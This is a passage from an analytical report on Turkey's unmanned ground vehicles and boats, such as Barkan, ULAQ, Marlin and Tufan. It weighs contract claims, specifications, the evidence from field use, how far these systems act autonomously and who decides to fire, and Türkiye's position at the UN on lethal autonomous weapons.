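On 5 May 2026, at the SAHA fair, SSB and Havelsan signed another agreement, this one for Barkan 3. Yüzde 100 Yerli called it a new procurement contract, but Havelsan's own text, published in EDR Magazine's *HAVELSAN advances BARKAN UGV family with version 3 at SAHA Expo* (2026), calls it a "contract amendment". An amendment can change the design of vehicles already on order without adding any. Havelsan's wording is more reliable, and it also matches Army Recognition's *HAVELSAN's BARKAN 3 Armed UGV Positions Türkiye at the Forefront* (2026), which reports that the amendment followed extra requirements from the army and that BOİKA-1 covered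 both Barkan 2 and Barkan 3.

By then Havelsan had largely completed deliveries of the Barkan 2s under the contract, according to Yüzde 100 Yerli, while Army Recognition reported that acceptance was finished. Barkan 3's acceptance tests were due before the end of 2026. On 2 October, Havelsan's general manager, Mehmet Akif Nacar, said that the vehicle would go to a test range within days and that the first deliveries would come early in the year, presumably 2027 (Balaban, 2026, *HAVELSAN’dan Gövde Gösterisi*).

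None of these announcements gives a quantity or a price. "Mass production" could therefore mean a dozen vehicles or several hundred.

### The three versions compared

Each Barkan has been bigger than the last. The figures below for the first two versions come mainly from Yüzde 100 Yerli and Azman (2026), and those for Barkan 3 from Army Recognition. The first version's speed and longer endurance come from TurDef's *HAVELSAN’s Barkan UGV Pasts Tests*.

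| | Barkan 1 | Barkan 2 | Barkan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 400 to 500 kg | 750 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Payload | 200 kg | 400 kg | 200 to 250 kg |
| Top speed | Over 12 km/h | Not given | 25 km/h |
| Endurance | 3 or 8 hours | 5 hours | Up to 5 hours at full load |
| Highest obstacle | 15 cm | 25 cm | 35 cm |
| Machine gun | 7.62 mm | 7.62 mm; 12.7 mm in tests | 7.62 mm or 12.7 mm |

The two endurance figures for the first version differ by more than rounding could explain. The longer one may describe a vehicle that spends much of its time standing still and watching. Barkan 3 weighs a third more than Barkan 2, but its stated payload is only about half as large. Extra built-in equipment may take up some of the capacity, or the two payload figures may measure different things.

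Barkan 3 could travel at most 125 km, and only if it held its top speed for the full five hours. Rough ground, slopes and stops would all reduce that distance, and Havelsan has not claimed that the vehicle can sustain its top speed for that long.

The control link is probably the tighter limit. Barkan 3's tactical radio reaches 2 km with a clear line of sight, and its fibre-optic cable is 150 m long. It can also use a mobile phone network where available. Havelsan is working on ways to extend the radio's range, such as placing equipment on a rooftop. Beyond the range of these links, the vehicle would have to drive itself.

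Barkan 3 has more sensors for that purpose. Army Recognition lists 10 cameras for driving and awareness, a stereo camera, a radar and up to three lidars, which measure distances with laser light. Azman said the number of standard sensors had increased fourfold. The vehicle also has an anti-jamming antenna. Havelsan is changing the control panel so that one person can drive while another handles the weapon or cameras.

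The extra weight allows heavier weapons. The Barkan 3 at the SAHA fair had a 12.7 mm gun, according to Breaking Defense's *Havelsan unveils Barkan 3 unmanned ground vehicle*. Azman reported that it could also carry Karaok anti-tank missiles, and that earlier versions could use only light gun mounts. Havelsan had nevertheless tested a 12.7 mm weapon by 2023, when it was also planning trials with grenade launchers and small guided missiles. A Barkan has also launched a loitering munition, a small drone that circles before diving onto a target, according to Yüzde 100 Yerli. The army may have bought only some of these weapons.

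### Evidence of field use

Havelsan's May 2025 release contains the strongest claim about Barkan's record, that it "achieved successful outcomes in all activities within real operational zones". The release does not name a place, date, unit or type of mission, and it does not define success, which could mean hitting an enemy position or finishing a patrol without a breakdown. Ataoğlu said in the same release that his team had worked beside security forces in the field. That makes some use outside test ranges plausible, but both statements come from the company selling the vehicle.

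Makers have a commercial reason to want such a record. Bekdil (2023), in *Turkey seeks repeat of drone success story for land systems*, reported that several Turkish firms hoped the army's use of their ground vehicles would make them "combat-proven". Havelsan's release does not use that term, and "operational zones" may not mean that Barkan has fired at an enemy.

The more specific evidence comes from trials and exercises. Yüzde 100 Yerli reported that Barkan had driven more than 1,000 km in difficult conditions, including snow and mud. That distance gives a sense of its durability, but the report doesn't include how often it broke down or needed a person to take over.

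In October 2026 Barkan hit its assigned targets with a 12.7 mm gun at an army exercise in Polatlı, near Ankara, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *HAVELSAN sistemleri Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda yeteneklerini sergiledi* (2026). The article does not specify the version, but it was probably Barkan 3, since Nacar had said 12 days earlier that it was about to go to the range for this exercise. The firing is good evidence that the gun works on the vehicle, but the distance, the number of shots and whether Barkan was moving are not public. The exercise was also partly a display of the armed forces' firepower.

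Later that month, Barkan had tasks in an amphibious operation during the navy's TURNAs-2026 exercise, according to Yeni Akit's *Türkiye robot ordusunu sahaya sürdü* (2026). Kalaycı's *HAVELSAN, TURNAs-2026 Tatbikatı'nda İnsansız Sistemler Sergiledi* (2026), citing a company statement, reports that Havelsan's software combined data from more than 40 air, sea, land and underwater vehicles into one picture. The article describes the work of Havelsan's boats in some detail, but its only detail about Barkan is that it served on land.

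## How autonomous are these systems, and who decides to fire?

In every Turkish test whose firing arrangements are public, a person fired the weapon or picked the target. The makers claim much more autonomy for their software in steering, recognising objects and coordinating groups. No maker has publicly described a boat or vehicle choosing a target and attacking it without human approval, but Aselsan has not made clear whether its expendable boat Tufan could do so.

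### Five functions behind one word

"Autonomous" can refer to at least five functions: steering, detecting and identifying objects, choosing which of them to attack, firing, and dividing tasks with other vehicles. Software that is good at one of these can be useless at another.

In the table, "claimed" means the maker, SSB or the trade press says the machine has the function. "Shown" means a public test or exercise included the function, even if the maker reported the result.

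| | Moving | Detecting objects | Choosing a target | Firing | Dividing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAQ | Claimed | Claimed (image processing) | Not published | Operator decides, according to a press report | Not published |
| Marlin | Shown under remote control | Shown with floating mines | Not published | Shown by remote control | Not published |
| Sancar | Claimed | Claimed (image processing) | Not published | Not published | Not published |
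| Tufan | Claimed | Claimed | Hinted at, without limits | Not published | Claimed |
| Barkan 3 | Claimed | Claimed | Not published | No autonomous firing, according to a secondary source | Claimed |

The entries for Sancar are based on Havelsan's press release about the boat's commissioning, which Naval News published. Havelsan said the boat has "mission autonomy", AI-based image processing and remote command. It did not define mission autonomy or explain who fires the weapons.

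The only explicit statement about firing for Barkan 3 comes from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *AI-Enabled Military Ground Vehicle BARKAN 3 Unveiled in Turkey* lists autonomous navigation and AI-supported target detection, but says the vehicle does not currently have authority to fire by itself. An AI system wrote that summary from news coverage, so it is weak evidence, though it is consistent with Havelsan's plan for a control panel at which one person drives and another handles the weapon.

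### ULAQ and the phrase "fully autonomous"

Demir, then head of SSB, wrote on Twitter on 11 December 2022 that SSB was giving ULAQ new capabilities and "making it fully autonomous". The Defense Post's *Turkey OKs First ULAQ Unmanned Vessel Procurement Deal* reproduced the Turkish original, which also describes work in progress.

TurDef reported on the same project that the boat would patrol by itself but that "the operator will decide about using any weapon". This is compatible with Demir's statement if he meant only the boat's movement. TurDef's list of design changes supports that reading. The designers had lengthened the hull for rougher seas, added sensors for full autonomy, and made the control station small enough to carry in a bag. An operator would still need that station, and none of the listed changes involved automatic firing.

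Ares had used similar words while the prototype was still in testing. The shipyard told Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* that an operator could steer ULAQ directly from a mobile station or monitor it from there in "fully autonomous mode", so by full autonomy Ares meant operation under supervision.

Ocean News' *Turkey Takes Its Unmanned Systems Ambition to the Seas* reports that engineers were still working to increase ULAQ's autonomy by 2026, partly in response to experience with the boat in Qatar. It describes ULAQ's payloads as operable "remotely or autonomously", but a payload can be a camera, a sonar or a gun, so this does not establish that the gun can fire without an operator. Qatar's coast guard controls the gun on its ULAQ from the shore.

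### Marlin's missile and mine detector

Marlin provides the clearest evidence of who decides to fire. In March 2023 SSB released video of the boat launching a Kuzgun missile for the first time, in the Gulf of Saros in north-western Türkiye. Yaylali reported in *Marlin armed USV fires Kuzgun-KY missile* that the command came by remote control from a station on land. The launcher seemed to have replaced the boat's electronic warfare equipment for the test. A person therefore decided to fire, but the test did not show how much the software had helped to find or track the target.

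The best-documented use of AI on any of these boats is Marlin's detection of floating mines, which Sefine and Aselsan added without new hardware. Daily Sabah's *Turkish armed unmanned vessel gains mine warfare capability* (2025) reports that Sefine's research centre trained a deep learning model, which learns patterns from examples, on real and synthetic images. Synthetic images are useful because photographs of drifting mines are scarce. But a model can learn quirks of artificial images that do not occur at sea, so trials on real water matter.

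The software first scans pictures from Marlin's cameras for anything unusual on the surface. It then compares each object's shape, surroundings and "frequency signature" (probably its visual texture) with the classes it has learned, which include mines, pieces of net, driftwood and other debris.

Marlin used the software in October 2025 at a NATO event in Istanbul that SSB coordinated. According to Daily Sabah, the boat detected and classified drifting mines and worked with other units. TurDef's *STM Demonstrates Unmanned Teaming to Counter Drifting Mines* gives STM's aircraft a larger role, with the Togan drone scouting, Marlin relaying target information, and Kargu, an expendable drone, moving in on the mine. Marlin may well have both detected mines and relayed information, but the two accounts make it hard to tell how much of the detection it did itself.

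Daily Sabah reported "high accuracy" but gave no figures. The most useful figures would be the share of mines the software missed and the number of harmless objects it mistook for mines. The event shows that Marlin can recognise one kind of object in one setting. Telling a warship from a ferry is a different task, and a mistake could kill civilians, whereas mistaking driftwood for a mine might waste one drone.

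### Claims about swarms

One test of whether a group of boats works as a swarm is to remove a boat or add a target partway through a run and see whether the group adjusts without new orders. No Turkish maker has published results from such a test for the systems in the table.

The fullest public test was a 2023 drill with eight of Aselsan's older Albatros-S boats, one of which hit and sank a 22 m ship off Mersin. The defence ministry called the drill the world's first swarm attack to combine boats and an aerial drone. Overt Defense's *Turkey Demonstrates Swarm Attack Capabilities of ALBATROS-S Kamikaze USVs* (2023) describes boats that can divide up a mission, avoid one another and continue after losses without central control. They can also run semi-autonomously or by remote control.

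The test covered little of this. A Bayraktar TB2 drone found the ship, and the control station then directed the boats to it, according to Navy Leaders' *SINKEX*. The boat that struck the ship had been fitted with a warhead for the test. If it was the only armed boat, the planners had chosen the attacker before the group set off. They had also removed fuel and oil from the target, so it was probably not manoeuvring under its own power. The boats may have kept formation by themselves, which is difficult at sea, but people chose the target and probably the boat that attacked it.

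Aselsan makes larger claims for Tufan. Its sponsored text on Naval News describes "distributed swarm intelligence", in which subgroups of boats scout, watch and strike at the same time. Ahmet Akyol, the head of Aselsan, said in August 2026 that Tufan could attack as a swarm and that multiple attacks would seriously affect an opponent, according to Haberler's *TUFAN Kamikaze İDA, TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan'da ilk kez suya indirildi* (2026). Yaylali wrote that both Tufan and STM's Yaktu share data in real time and allocate tasks autonomously, which describes their design. Tufan's builder has announced completed sea trials, but not whether they involved more than one boat.

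Havelsan's "digital troops" concept combines unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats with AI in the software that commands them. Şevket Ünal, a Havelsan vice president, told Breaking Defense in May 2026 that the company had tried a mixed swarm and had "just started with eight units". Ünal expected to move to tens of smaller, faster units. Ünal also said joint swarming between Barkan 3 and two Havelsan drones, Baha and Bozbey, was "ready for deployment" and could enter the field that year. But Barkan 3 had not yet passed its acceptance tests. Ünal did not specify which eight units took part in the trial or which decisions they made themselves.

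In October 2026 Havelsan published a more detailed demonstration with only two vehicles. An unmanned boat built by VN Maritime navigated by itself, and a Sagan drone made by Asisguard took off from it autonomously and dropped a 60 mm mortar round on a designated target. Havelsan's press release, carried in Naval News' *HAVELSAN Demonstrates Coordinated Unmanned Air and Maritime Operations* (2026), describes the attack as "under operator control", so a person controlled the weapon even though software moved the vehicles. The demonstration shows that Havelsan's software can coordinate machines from different manufacturers, but two vehicles doing jobs assigned in advance are far from being a swarm.

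### When an expendable boat loses its radio link

A boat with a gun can steer itself while a person decides whether to fire, and if the radio link fails, the gun does not have to fire. Steering and attacking can't be separated in this way on an expendable boat, because it attacks by steering into its target. The autonomous navigation that is fairly harmless on a patrol boat is then used to kill.

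The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the defender's jamming is strongest. At Tufan's claimed top speed of 50 knots, the last nautical mile takes 72 seconds. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 740 m in that time, so a boat that just continued to the ship's last known position would probably miss.

The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the boat does next:

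- It can turn away, stop or destroy itself, which ends the mission.
- It can use its cameras to follow the particular ship that an operator has already approved. A person has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack.
- It can search for a suitable ship and attack what it finds, which leaves the choice of target to software.

Aselsan's public claims are compatible with all three. According to Naval Technology, Tufan has several links, including direct radio, a network between boats, satellite and mobile phone data. Losing one would not necessarily cut off the operator. The boat is designed to keep working without satellite navigation or communications, and AI and image processing support "target engagement and attack". Unmanned Systems Technology's *TUFAN*, a supplier listing, goes further, advertising AI-based "target detection and engagement for autonomous attack profiles".

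These descriptions suggest that Tufan could finish an attack after losing contact, but they do not establish whether an operator must approve the target first. Ozberk noted in August 2026 that the boat's degree of autonomy and control arrangements were not public. The lists of radio links show how an operator can reach the boat, but not what it may do alone.

Similar doubts apply to the other expendable boats. Albatros-S can work without communications, according to Daily Sabah, and Overt Defense reported that it can end a mission autonomously "with various maneuvers", which could mean breaking off an attack or completing one. STM calls Yaktu an "autonomous strike platform". Its launch text, in Naval News' *STM Unveils YAKTU Swarm Kamikaze Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, promises uninterrupted operations through direct radio and satellite links but doesn't explain what the boat does if those links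 fail.

Underwater vehicles face the problem even without jamming, since ordinary radio barely passes through seawater. Aselsan offers the small Kılıç 10 with an optional control wire. The wire keeps the operator in contact and an enemy cannot jam it by radio, but it limits how far the vehicle can go. The Kılıç 10 also has acoustic communication and an autonomous mode.

### Türkiye's position at the United Nations

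Türkiye supports human control of weapons in general terms but opposes a treaty that would require it. *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*, Türkiye's paper on military AI, states that human control, judgment, oversight and accountability must remain central to decisions. In another statement, Türkiye committed itself to "meaningful human control" without defining the term.

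Its votes have been more cautious. Türkiye abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. It abstained again in December 2024, when 166 states voted in favour and three against, according to the roll call for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later the vote was 164 to six, and Türkiye was one of seven abstainers, along with China, Iran and Poland, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2025 resolution urged states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but did not ban anything.

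Türkiye prefers to handle the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that can cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Türkiye's *Working Paper* (2024) called it "the right forum". The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Experts from the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text in early September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Shortly before its adoption, the Turkish delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The delegate added that the text should leave room for autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection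 and navigation". Türkiye opposed using the work as a step towards a binding agreement, and it did not want a duty to share source code or training data.

The navigation exception is modest for ULAQ or Barkan, but for Tufan it could cover the whole attack if a person had approved the mission at the start. The wording implies this, but it is not a declared policy, since the delegate did not mention expendable boats.

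The text describes autonomous weapons by what a system "is capable of", whatever its makers designed it for. The chair of the talks then distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel had picked out and a general category within which the system chose its own targets. On that reading, sending four Tufans against one identified convoy differs from ordering them to attack any warship in an area, because the second order would leave the boats to select their targets, even if the same software carried out both orders.

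Türkiye does not appear to have published a domestic rule that requires a person to approve each attack. In its submission, Türkiye suggests that national and international law should clarify who is responsible when AI-enabled operations go wrong, but neither the submission nor the September statement cites an existing Turkish rule. The armed forces may have internal instructions. The general laws of war apply in any case, though Türkiye is not party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets detailed rules for protecting civilians and reviewing new weapons.

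In November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is close to what Türkiye had asked for, although activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

### The case for autonomy and the objections

Ares presents ULAQ as a way to do dangerous work without putting a crew at risk, and Aselsan makes the same argument for its unmanned boats. This is a good argument for taking people off the boat but a much weaker one for removing the operator, because a remotely controlled boat keeps crews out of danger just as well as one that picks its own targets.

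Jamming is a better reason for autonomy. Aselsan argues that navies need systems that can work in contested environments, and a boat that depends on constant instructions is useless once an enemy cuts the link. But this argument, too, is stronger for navigation than for attack. A boat could find its way home under jamming and still need human approval to strike. The navy would have to forgo some attacks under that rule. How many would depend on how well the links hold up, which no published test has measured.

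The Turkish government also says that AI can identify targets more precisely and so reduce civilian casualties. That is possible, but it depends on error rates, which the makers have not published for ULAQ, Marlin, Sancar, Tufan or Barkan.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a statement reported by WZDM, an American radio station, that "we cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines". Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because it is about the principle of who may decide to kill. Human Rights Watch (2024) named Türkiye among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons for air, land and sea, and wants a treaty to restrict such weapons. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained after the November meeting that states had settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

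Türkiye acknowledges in its submission that when an AI-enabled system hits the wrong target, it may be unclear who is responsible. It suggests keeping records that allow investigators to trace each decision, but such records are hard to keep for an expendable boat. Tufan can send live images to its operator, but not while every link is jammed, and anything stored only on board would probably be destroyed in the explosion. Software has the most control during such jamming, so those are also the attacks about which investigators would have the least evidence.
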